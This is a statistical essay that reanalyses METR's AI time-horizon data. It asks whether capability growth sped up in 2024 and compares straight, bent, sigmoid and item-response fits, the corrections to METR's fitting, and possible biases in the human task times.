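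The scatter of the models around the trend line gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty that the published TH1.1 intervals omit. METR's announcement lists new horizons for seven record-setters since 2023, which are the two versions of GPT-4 and the five models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 used above. A line through these seven has a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's figure. The standard regression formula, which uses only the models' scatter around the line, gives a 95% interval of 96 to 206 days. METR's interval, which accounts only for tasks and runs, is 107 to 161 days. METR's fit contains 11 record-setters, and the other four would probably narrow the regression interval. Even so, the number of models seems to matter at least as much here as the choice of tasks, and the wider interval includes the long-run figure of 196 days.

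The seven points scatter so widely around a straight line because the two versions of GPT-4, eight months apart, have almost the same horizon, while the horizons of later models climb steeply. A regression on only the five models from 2024 and 2025 gives a doubling time of 90 days, with an interval of 68 to 133 days. METR gives no interval for its estimate of 89 days, so this one is a rough substitute. It comfortably excludes 196 days, but it leaves out the errors the models share because they were tested on the same tasks, and it doesn't allow for the choice of 2024 as the starting point.

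The intervals are also a poor guide to whether TH1.1 and TH1 agree. TH1.1's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and, as METR points out, TH1.1 kept many of the old ones. Estimates from two suites that share most of their tasks should differ less than estimates from two separate draws, so the shift of 34 days is more surprising than its place inside the interval suggests.

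### Why 89 days against 196 is not a test

The most tempting comparison in METR's table is between the bottom row and the top one. But the top row includes the models in the bottom row, so it is not an estimate of the pace before 2024. How the recent models enter the whole-period line can be worked out exactly. If one splits the models into an early and a recent group, the slope of the line through all of them is a weighted average:

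s(all) = w₁ × s(early) + w₂ × s(recent) + w₃ × s(between)

Here s(between) is the slope of the line joining the average point of the early group to the average point of the recent one. Each weight is that component's share of the total squared spread in release dates. In the first paper's data, with five models up to November 2023 and six from March 2024 on, the slope within the early group gets 40% of the weight, the slope within the recent group gets less than 2%, and s(between) gets the rest.

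So a recent change of pace barely affects the whole-period figure. If horizons had doubled every seven months until March 2024 and every four months from then on, a line fitted through these 11 release dates would still show a doubling time of 6.4 months. A steady figure of about 196 days for all years therefore isn't evidence that growth stayed constant.

The rows' intervals aren't enough to judge the gap between them. Both fits use the same recent models and many of the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and the uncertainty of the difference depends on that correlation. The since-2023 and since-2024 rows also aren't two separate signs of a faster pace. With the seven listed models, the drop in doubling time from 131 days to 90 comes entirely from removing the two versions of GPT-4.

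A proper comparison would resample both the models and the tasks, fit the models before and after the supposed break separately in each resample, and take the difference between the slopes. METR's table gives no doubling time for the early models alone, but the first and last of them give a rough estimate. If GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds, the average doubling time from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was 7.7 months using GPT-4's TH1 horizon and 9.2 months using its TH1.1 horizon. Compared with METR's figures since 2024, these estimates imply that the pace roughly doubled on TH1 and roughly tripled on TH1.1.

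## Tests of a straight trend against a bent or curved one

METR's published doubling times come from separate straight lines fitted to overlapping sets of models. Fitting a straight line and a bent line to the same models tests more directly whether the pace changed. The bent line has two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint. It always fits at least as well as the straight line, because it becomes a straight line when both segments have the same slope. The comparison therefore needs a rule for how much better the bent line must fit to be preferred.

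### What a bend has to gain

The usual rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a line fitted by least squares to n models, leaving out constants,

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, and k is the number of parameters in the fit. A closer fit lowers the first term, each extra parameter raises the second, and the line with the lower total is preferred.

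A bent line has two more parameters than a straight one, the change of slope and the date of the break. With 17 models, the number METR counted as frontier models on TH1, each parameter adds a penalty of ln 17 = 2.83, so the bend adds 5.67. The bent line scores better if 17 × ln(RSS bent / RSS straight) is below −5.67. The ratio must then be below e^(−5.67/17) = 0.72, so the residual sum of squares has to fall by about 28%.

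A bent line can meet that threshold more easily than it might seem, because the fit puts the bend wherever it helps most. If 17 evenly spaced models had a constant trend and independent noise, a bent line would still beat a straight one roughly 15 to 20% of the time, depending on how close to the ends of the series the bend may lie. About half of those false bends would point upwards. Keeping false alarms to 5% would require a fall of about 40%.

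### A break in the spring of 2024

An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong used BIC to compare a straight line and a bent line fitted to METR's frontier series, and the bent line scored better. The analyst then refitted both lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, and the bent line still scored clearly better.

One commenter, who had worked on this kind of regression in the 1980s and 1990s, warned that the location of the hinge is usually unstable, especially when the two slopes are close, and bet that it would move by several months. The analyst answered with the breakpoints from the repeated fits:

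| Percentile | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The middle half of the breakpoints lies within 11 weeks, a narrower range than the commenter expected, but one fit in twenty put the break at the start of 2023 or earlier. The upper limit is sharp largely because of release dates. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, and the previous record was set by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the breakpoints fall in the six months between those releases, when no model set a record that could show exactly where the line bent.

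The spread is also too narrow to serve as an error bar, because every reduced series shares 80% of its models with the full one. For a smooth quantity such as a slope, statisticians double the spread from 20% deletions to get a standard error (the factor is the square root of 0.8/0.2). Doubling is only a rough guide for a breakpoint, which isn't a smooth quantity, but the uncertainty in the true date is surely larger than the spread in the table.

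Another commenter objected to the comparison itself, since one can always use an extra parameter to fit the last point. The analyst replied that this was the reason for using BIC, which adds a penalty for each parameter. The commenter found the size of the penalty arbitrary and, when asked for an alternative, suggested starting from subjective odds, say 4 to 1 for the straight line, and updating them by how well each line predicts the data.

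BIC approximates that calculation, so the two positions are closer than they look. A difference of D between two BIC values corresponds to odds of about e^(D/2). For someone who starts at 4 to 1 for the straight line, the bent line becomes the likelier one only if its BIC is lower by more than 2 × ln 4 = 2.8. With 17 models, the residual sum of squares then has to fall by 39%, instead of the 28% needed at even starting odds. A 5% false-alarm rate requires a similar fall. The approximation is poor for the date of the break, though, because BIC treats the date as an ordinary parameter and, unlike Andrews's thresholds, doesn't allow for the search over dates.

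A bent line fits the published TH1 horizons better than a straight one, by a comfortable margin on either standard. This comparison uses the 16 models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 that set a record, with horizons of about 2, 9 and 36 seconds for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A straight line through them has a doubling time of 6.4 months. A line that bends at the release of GPT-4o has a doubling time of a little over seven months before the bend and 4.4 months after it, and its residual sum of squares is about 60% smaller.

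The straight line narrowly wins if the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was as low as half a second, a value METR has treated as equally possible. The best upward bend then reduces the residual sum of squares by only about 27%. If GPT-2 is left out altogether, the reduction is a little over 50% and the bent line wins again.

Fitting better than a straight line is also weak evidence for a bend, because a single jump in level fits better than a straight line too. A level shift has the same number of parameters as a bend (the size of the jump and its date), so BIC penalizes both equally. In the same 16 models, the best level shift is a jump of about one doubling at Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months before and after. It reduces the residual sum of squares by 48%. The bend fits better than the level shift, with odds of about 8 to 1 in its favor, but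 the odds drop below 3 to 1 without Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier series therefore contains fairly good evidence that growth was not steady, but much weaker evidence that the cause was a lasting change of slope and not a single jump.

All these odds assume that the models' errors are independent, so a shared error that grows with task length would also count as evidence for a bend under BIC.

The date of the break helps in assessing possible causes. The analyst first considered training on human ratings of a model's answers, but dismissed it because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in 2022. The next candidate was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to do this routinely, came out in September 2024, almost five months after the median breakpoint, and several models without such training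 already lie on the faster line. The analyst still leaned towards this explanation, more so after fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. A commenter preferred reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which developers may have used before they trained models to reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time, which would fit this explanation. The data don't fix the date of the break precisely enough to show which explanation is right.

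### Four curves through the same results

The forum analysis treats each horizon as a known number. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which dates from February 2026, instead estimates everything at once with an item response model. Each AI model has an ability and each task a difficulty. The difficulty depends on the logarithm of the human time plus a random deviation, because some one-hour tasks are much harder for an AI than others. Ability follows a curve over time, and the analyst tried four curves on the TH1.1 results:

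| Curve | Parameters | Growth it describes | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | faster or slower than exponential | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
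| Saturating | 4 | S-shaped, with a ceiling on ability | almost never | almost never |

(The 125 years come from discussions of the AI Futures timelines model, as a possible threshold for a fully automated coder.)

The four curves describe the past about equally well. The analyst compared them by leave-one-out prediction, which estimates the probability a curve would give to each result if it were fitted without that result, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The totals differ by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates match the actual ones almost equally well. The analyst also fitted a fifth curve, on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The data contained no information about that date, since the estimate stayed where the analyst's prior assumptions had put it.

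Leave-one-out prediction is an easy test for a trend to pass, however, because the same model's results on all the other tasks still provide most of the information about its ability. A curve that is badly wrong about next year can pass. Leaving out whole models, especially the newest, and predicting their results would be a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group, later made a comparison of this kind with eight candidate curves.

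The power law allows past growth to have been either slower or faster than exponential, and the estimated growth was faster. The analyst concluded that, at least in this model, the data do not support growth slower than exponential.

The post's straight-line fit doesn't test whether growth accelerated, because TH1.1 has no models from before 2023 and the data therefore begin roughly where the supposed bend is. The fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That is well below seven months, but it describes only the later segment of the supposed bent line. The post's title is easy to misread for the same reason. The four trajectories that the data can't distinguish are all ways for the recent trend to continue, and none has a break in it.

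The analyst had considered a bent line with a break around the release of o1. By eye, it fitted METR's original plots better than a straight line, but the analyst left it out because the early models were missing. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's paper, then pointed out in a comment that METR had published results going back to 2019. He doubted that most of the curves would fit the earlier trend, and guessed that a straight line and a power law slightly steeper than exponential would fit best over the whole range.

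The analyst later added an appendix to the post that merges the TH1 and TH1.1 results. With the merged data, the scores of the four curves moved even closer together, to within about three points. But the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce what the analyst calls "a visible kink", which a single smooth curve has trouble fitting. All four curves are smooth, so their similar scores are not evidence against a curve with a kink. The analyst did not fit one because each run of the statistical model takes a long time.

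In a later comment on the post, a data science student compared a straight line with a bent one and reported a break in early 2024. The bent line received 64% of the weight under stacking, a method that mixes the predictions of several models in the proportion that best predicts held-out results. That weight is not a 64% probability that the trend bent, and two models that predict almost equally well can receive quite unequal weights. The student said that these two fit almost equally well and called the result a lean, not a clear win.

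The student's slope after the break is 7.7 times the slope before it, whereas shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would multiply the slope by only 1.75. The early segment is probably so flat because it consists mostly of the GPT-4 models, whose horizons on TH1.1 grew by less than half a doubling per year, so part of this bend is the end of that slow period. To check whether the later pace is also faster than the long-run trend, we can use only the three models from 2019 to 2022.

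The original post treats human times as known, so the student added a layer for errors in them. The student based the size of these errors on a remark by Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR. Barry had said that only about 60% of METR's expert estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time on tasks that had both. Allowing for these errors changed the results little, in line with the small changes in doubling time that ErnestScribbler found. In its March note on modelling choices, METR also thought it fairly unlikely that Bayesian models, or models that let difficulty differ from human time, would move horizons outside the published intervals. Barry's own Bayesian version gave somewhat longer 50% horizons than METR's, mostly within those intervals.

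### A curve that levels off

A different group looked at the same measurements and concluded that growth was already slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the TH1 horizons of 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling that the time horizon approaches, r sets how fast it rises, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the horizon is gaining the most minutes per month. METR's paper had mentioned a sigmoid with an inflection far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues found one already in the past, on 6 June 2025. They claimed only that the data supported a levelling-off in AI progress about as well as continued exponential growth.

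A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. This curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, when the record time horizon was between o3's 94 minutes and Grok 4's 109, so its ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. The curve is therefore easy to check against the time horizons of later models.

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, but its data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the ceiling. This measurement alone does not refute the ceiling, because the lower end of METR's interval is 1 hour 49 minutes. But including Claude Opus 4.5 would have removed most of the levelling-off at the end of the series.

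Claude Opus 4.6 made the case much clearer. METR published its first estimate for the model 11 days after the date on the preprint. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is above the 3.3-hour ceiling. Some of the difference comes from the change of suite, since TH1.1 gave the models of 2025 horizons up to about 55% longer than TH1 did. Dividing 5.3 by 1.55 gives 3.4 hours, which is still just above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, uses this curve as its main example of forecasters who expect a trend to flatten at the moment they happen to be looking at it.

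METR's general argument against fitting sigmoids explains how a curve can follow the data closely and still get the ceiling so wrong. According to the METR results page, the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings. This follows from the formula. Long before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is approximately

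h(t) ≈ C × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(r × t)

On the left side of a sigmoid, the ceiling C and the inflection date t₀ affect the curve almost entirely through the product C × e^(−r × t₀), where r is the growth rate. If C doubles and t₀ moves later by one doubling time, the product stays the same and the left side of the curve barely changes. Even when the horizon has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid and the matching exponential differ by only 11%, far less than the error in any one horizon. The ceiling becomes measurable only once growth has visibly slowed. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, only a few models from between April and November 2025 showed any sign of slowing.

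Ge and colleagues' fitting method gave those few models nearly all the influence. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors, while giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero adds 29. A rough reconstruction of the curve, based on the inflection date and the horizons around it, gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, compared with a measured 5.4 minutes. The curve misses GPT-2 and GPT-3 by far larger factors, so it can't be used to describe the trend since 2019.

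The sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it looks, because METR did not fit its line to minimise errors in minutes and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both points and call such comparisons unfair. The logarithmic scale seems the better choice, since measurement errors in horizons are roughly proportional (a factor of two either way, rather than a fixed number of minutes).

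The second model in the paper is more relevant to an acceleration. It multiplies two components:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Each component is a sigmoid, up to a constant, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Ge and colleagues suggest that base ability grew exponentially as developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off, and that reasoning kept overall growth going. In their fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning has its inflection point on 6 June 2026, a year later than the single curve's.

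On a logarithmic plot, the reasoning factor starts at 1, rises, and levels off when reasoning ability does, which is a level shift spread over a few years. During the shift, the slope is steeper than base ability alone would produce, so a fit to those years would show a bend. The acceleration would have been real but temporary, because the slope afterwards falls back to that of base ability, which in this model is close to zero by then.

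The paper also includes a theorem about many such components multiplied together, with inflection points at regular intervals. Growth in this idealised version is exponential at first, slows as one component after another levels off, and ends in a plateau. But the theorem leaves out the "1 +" in the formula. Without it, the logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms of sigmoids, and the slope of that sum always falls. The idealised model therefore describes how growth might end, but it can't produce a speed-up at any date and so doesn't explain why growth was faster after 2024 than before.

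The two-part model has little empirical support. Its mean squared error is 204, much worse than the single sigmoid's 27, although Ge and colleagues fitted it differently, to the success and failure of each AI model on each task. A version with exponentials in place of the two sigmoids had an even larger error of 2,875. With five or more parameters for the trend and 15 AI models, only eight of them released after reasoning models first appeared, this ranking is weak evidence. The failure of the 3.3-hour ceiling rules out one particular sigmoid but doesn't refute the two-part model, because a sigmoid with a ceiling of a hundred or a thousand hours would have looked the same so far.

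Whether the trend bent in 2024 and which curve it follows now are separate questions that depend on different AI models. The first requires data on models from before 2024, and of these tests only the forum analysis and the student's fit address it directly. Both favour a bend, one of them only slightly. The four smooth curves and the single sigmoid address the second question, on which the data up to early 2026 ruled out almost nothing except an early ceiling. Someone can accept the bend and still expect the faster trend to continue, steepen or level off.

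Whether the trend changed pace in 2024 can still affect estimates of how long it will last. For a trend that nobody understands, an Astral Codex Ten post proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the post estimates that AI progress will continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. If the pace changed in the spring of 2024, the faster trend was only two years old when the post appeared, and the same formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years.

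## Whether the tasks and the scale produce the change

The tests that favoured a bend relied on METR's horizon estimates being accurate. A flaw in the tasks, the measured human completion times or the fitted curves could make steady progress look like a bend if it affected the 2024 and 2025 models differently from earlier ones.

### An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the TH1.1 results of 26 AI models without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Their first statistical model is

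log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α is the AI's ability, and β is the same for every AI. In METR's version, f(log₂ t) is log₂ t. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can take any shape as long as it never falls. All the AIs share one spline, so f converts human time into a difficulty that is the same for every AI.

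Their second model is an item response model, in which a task's difficulty is the sum of f(log₂ t), a random deviation for the task's family, and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for the fact that an AI's repeated runs on the same task tend to agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs would have all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so a sixth run on the same task adds little information.

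In both versions, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the time humans need. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch also improves predictions. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their models beat a version of METR's curve on all 12. Most of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, although the gain for any individual AI was usually too small to distinguish from zero.

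The best models' horizons passed through this range at about the time of the supposed bend. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Horizons may have risen quickly in 2024 because tasks of 5, 10 and 20 minutes were about equally hard, so an AI that could do some of them could soon do most of them. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation.

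Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of human time adds only a quarter as much difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes as it does outside that range, and that ability grows at a steady pace that doubles the horizon every seven months outside it. The range contains 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 27 months. The frontier would instead cross it in about seven months, with the horizon doubling every 1.8 months. Past 30 minutes, the horizon would go back to doubling every seven months, so the easy stretch would produce a level shift and not a lasting change of slope.

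Measured horizons slowed far less than that. On TH1.1, the horizon grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling time of 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, a range entirely above 30 minutes, it was 113 days. Easier doublings at short horizons may explain part of the fast growth in 2024, but the growth in 2025 needs another explanation. The idea also fits poorly with the 14 months before GPT-4o, when the frontier was already in the easy range but gained only half a doubling.

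In the same paper, Nguyen and Fithian also present evidence that METR's published horizons hardly depend on the flat stretch. They plotted each AI's ability α in place of its horizon and rescaled the result to match METR's units. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's recalculated horizons were. They attribute this to the fact that METR's curve uses an AI's results on every task, while the flat stretch covers only some of them. METR's number therefore behaves more like a general ability score than a literal task length.

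An R² of 0.996 doesn't quite settle whether the scale produced the change, because smooth rising series always correlate highly. If ability had grown in a straight line while METR's series bent halfway along, from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one, the R² between them would still be about 0.98 with evenly spaced models. At the observed R², the scale could have created at most about half of such a bend, and only if all the remaining disagreement between the series had that shape.

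Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only for plotting. They say they do not challenge the exponential growth, which they call an empirical finding, and they do not test for a change of slope. The argument that the flat stretch explains little of the bend is an inference from their results.

### The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026

A mistake in the curve fitting did steepen the trend. In METR's March note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry explains that until 3 March 2026 the fitting program did not simply look for the curve that best matched an agent's results. It maximised

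C × (fit to the results) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to keep estimates away from extreme values. The penalty on the steepness β made every curve shallower than the results justified. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A shallower curve lengthens strong agents' estimated horizons and shortens weak agents'. Suppose an agent's success rate is known only for one-hour tasks. If it passes 80% of them, its horizon must be longer than an hour, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. In METR's formula, the horizon is 4 hours with β = 1 and 5.7 hours with β = 0.8. If the agent passes only 20%, its horizon must be shorter than an hour, and the same change in β reduces it from 15 minutes to 10.6. Real agents have results at many task lengths, which limits this effect.

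The correction cut recent models' horizons by at most 20%, or 0.32 doublings. If the error grew steadily from zero to that size over two years, it added 0.16 doublings per year to the slope, about an eighth of the difference in slope between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. Without that error, a measured doubling time of 4 months would be 4.2 months. The correction to weak models adds a little to this effect.

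METR's doubling times from January 2026 still contain the error. For models released since 2023, the later figure without the error is about 129 days, almost the same as January's 131. The later figure also includes newer models, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the error.

The penalty may have even less effect on the change in slope. If it also lowered the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it steepened both the early and recent parts of the trend. Steepening both equally would make growth look faster throughout without creating a bend.

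### How far other choices move the newest models

Barry then varied the rest of the calculation. Much of the note concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. That horizon is near the limit of what the task suite can measure, so it depends on the analyst's choices more than any other model's does.

The logistic curve gives almost no probability to failure on a very easy task. Even strong agents sometimes fail such tasks, and a few of these failures make the whole curve shallow. Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. METR had acknowledged a similar oddity in January, when it noted that an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

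Barry tried about ten other curves. One kept the logistic shape but capped the chance of success at 99.5%. Others had thicker tails, were fitted by minimising squared errors, or were rolling averages of success rates that assumed no formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI best predicted task families left out of the fit, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

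Another check left out the 34 tasks that METR has published in some form, in case developers had trained on them. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one of these every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The most likely explanation is that the model is very good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that a few tasks can change a horizon by several hours.

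Barry was least sure about the human times. By the note's estimates, 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on the whole, for the same reason that the top scorers on a noisy exam were probably a bit lucky. Barry treated the errors as lognormal, and so symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Tomas Korenblit, the student who fitted a bent line to the TH1.1 results, found that extremely long human times are more common than a lognormal distribution implies.

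Capping every human time at eight hours is a crude remedy, and it cut recent horizons by 10 to 15% and older ones by less. Barry also used SIMEX, a method that adds noise to the data, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate them without noise. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7.6 hours, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

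The table shows how much these changes affect the slope. Its last column gives the doubling time of a line through GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, using METR's January horizons for the first five.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 h | 91 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9.0 h | 95 days |
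| Same steepness for every AI | 8.4 h | 96 days |
| Human times adjusted for noise | 7.6 h | 97 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | 98 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 h | 102 days |

The most severe change cuts the horizon by more than half but lengthens the doubling time by only 11 days, because the frontier horizon doubled about seven times over this period and the cut removes little more than one doubling from a single model. Most of these changes would also shorten the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. If that horizon were also 40% lower, the doubling time in the last row would be 108 days, still not much more than half the long-run figure.

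Comparisons over shorter periods depend much more on the exact horizon estimates. Over the 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 62 days if the newer model's horizon is 12 hours, and about 170 days if it is 7.2 hours. That range is too wide to judge the current pace from the last two models.

A more basic objection, made by the forum user shash42 in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), is that a steady doubling time follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give the same exponential trend. An individual's reanalysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, supports the reply. It replaces the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never becomes more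 likely as tasks get longer. For 18 frontier models, the 80% horizon doubles every 111 to 121 days, and a score based on the whole curve doubles about every 130 days.

### Constant errors and errors that grow with task length

Barry's noise adjustment treats the errors in human times as random, but they could also be biased in one direction, for instance because METR counts only successful human attempts. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no human completed. Counting the failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28 to 47%, which makes sense because a task that several professionals gave up on is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed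 by less than 10% in every version.

A simple formula shows how horizons can be so uncertain while their growth rate is not. Suppose the human times in the suite are related to the true ones by

recorded time = c × (true time)^k

Taking logarithms gives

log₂(recorded) = log₂ c + k × log₂(true)

The factor c does not affect the slope, but the exponent k multiplies it. With k = 1.2, a true doubling time of six months would appear as five months.

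The next table applies this to GPT-4o, which has a horizon of 5 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 560 days later and has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| If the recorded human times are | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 5 min | 5 h 20 min | 6.0 | 93 days |
| 2.3 times too long for every task | 2.2 min | 2 h 19 min | 6.0 | 93 days |
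| correct at 5 minutes, 2.3 times too long at 5 hours | 5 min | 2 h 19 min | 4.8 | 117 days |

When only the long tasks have the error, as in the third row, the measured growth is faster than the true growth. Even then, the true doubling time would be less than four months, well below seven.

If horizons had doubled every seven months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon would be only 31 minutes. The suite's length estimates would then have to be about ten times too long for five-hour tasks but accurate for five-minute tasks. The required error is this large partly because GPT-4o came at the end of a slow period. Starting from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowers it to a factor of about 3.7, which is still larger than the biggest reduction Barry could not rule out for the newest model (60%, or a factor of 2.5).

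An error with the same exponent k at all lengths would not produce a bend either, because it would speed up apparent growth as much before 2024 as after. To produce one, the exponent would have to be larger for long tasks than for short ones. Each recorded doubling would then add less real length among the long tasks, so the success rates of AIs should fall more gently there.

There is little sign that the human times for long tasks are inflated. METR's original paper plotted the average success rate of AI models against human time, and shash42 suspected that the straight line through the plot worked only for tasks of less than a minute. A commenter on the post repeated the calculation without the very short tasks and found that average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 for the full set, but the fit was much looser, with an R² of 0.51 instead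 of 0.83. The spline that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is also close to straight above 30 minutes. Neither result is conclusive, because long tasks might become harder for AIs faster than they become longer for people, which would hide inflated human times.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that could change the doubling time and that the public data can't test. The recorded human times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and so would the horizons of the newest models. Correcting the bias would make the estimated recent growth faster. If the people who did the five-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did the five-minute ones, the 93-day doubling time in the table would become 85 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

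The known errors in the human times for long tasks run in both directions. Selection among noisy estimates makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, while stronger professionals would make them look shorter. METR has only estimates for most of the longest tasks, so those times could be too long or too short.

### Training on similar tasks

Another worry in shash42's post is the topics of the tasks. In 2025 the frontier horizon on TH1 was mostly between one and four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Their topics are public, and many of the tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Developers have commercial reasons to train on these anyway, so an agent could improve a lot on this suite from training in two narrow fields.

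Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed almost 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour tasks, which lowered its horizon to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly hacking challenges. shash42 suspects that Anthropic avoided training on such skills in early 2025 because they are dangerous. A different training decision by Anthropic could have raised the horizon considerably without making the model better at other work.

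Leaving out the public tasks, as Barry did, guards against memorised answers but not against heavy training on the same kinds of problem, because the private tasks come from the same fields. If developers began to concentrate on software and machine-learning tasks in 2024, METR's horizons would have grown faster from then on, even if the human times and the curves were sound. The acceleration would be real for these tasks but might not extend to other abilities. Reanalyses of METR's results can't detect this, since they all use the same tasks.

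## Whether other benchmarks sped up at the same time

If the faster growth came only from METR's tasks, its figures for how long they take humans, or its curve fitting, scores on other benchmarks should have kept rising at their old pace through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI has done the most thorough checks.

### A bend in a combined index

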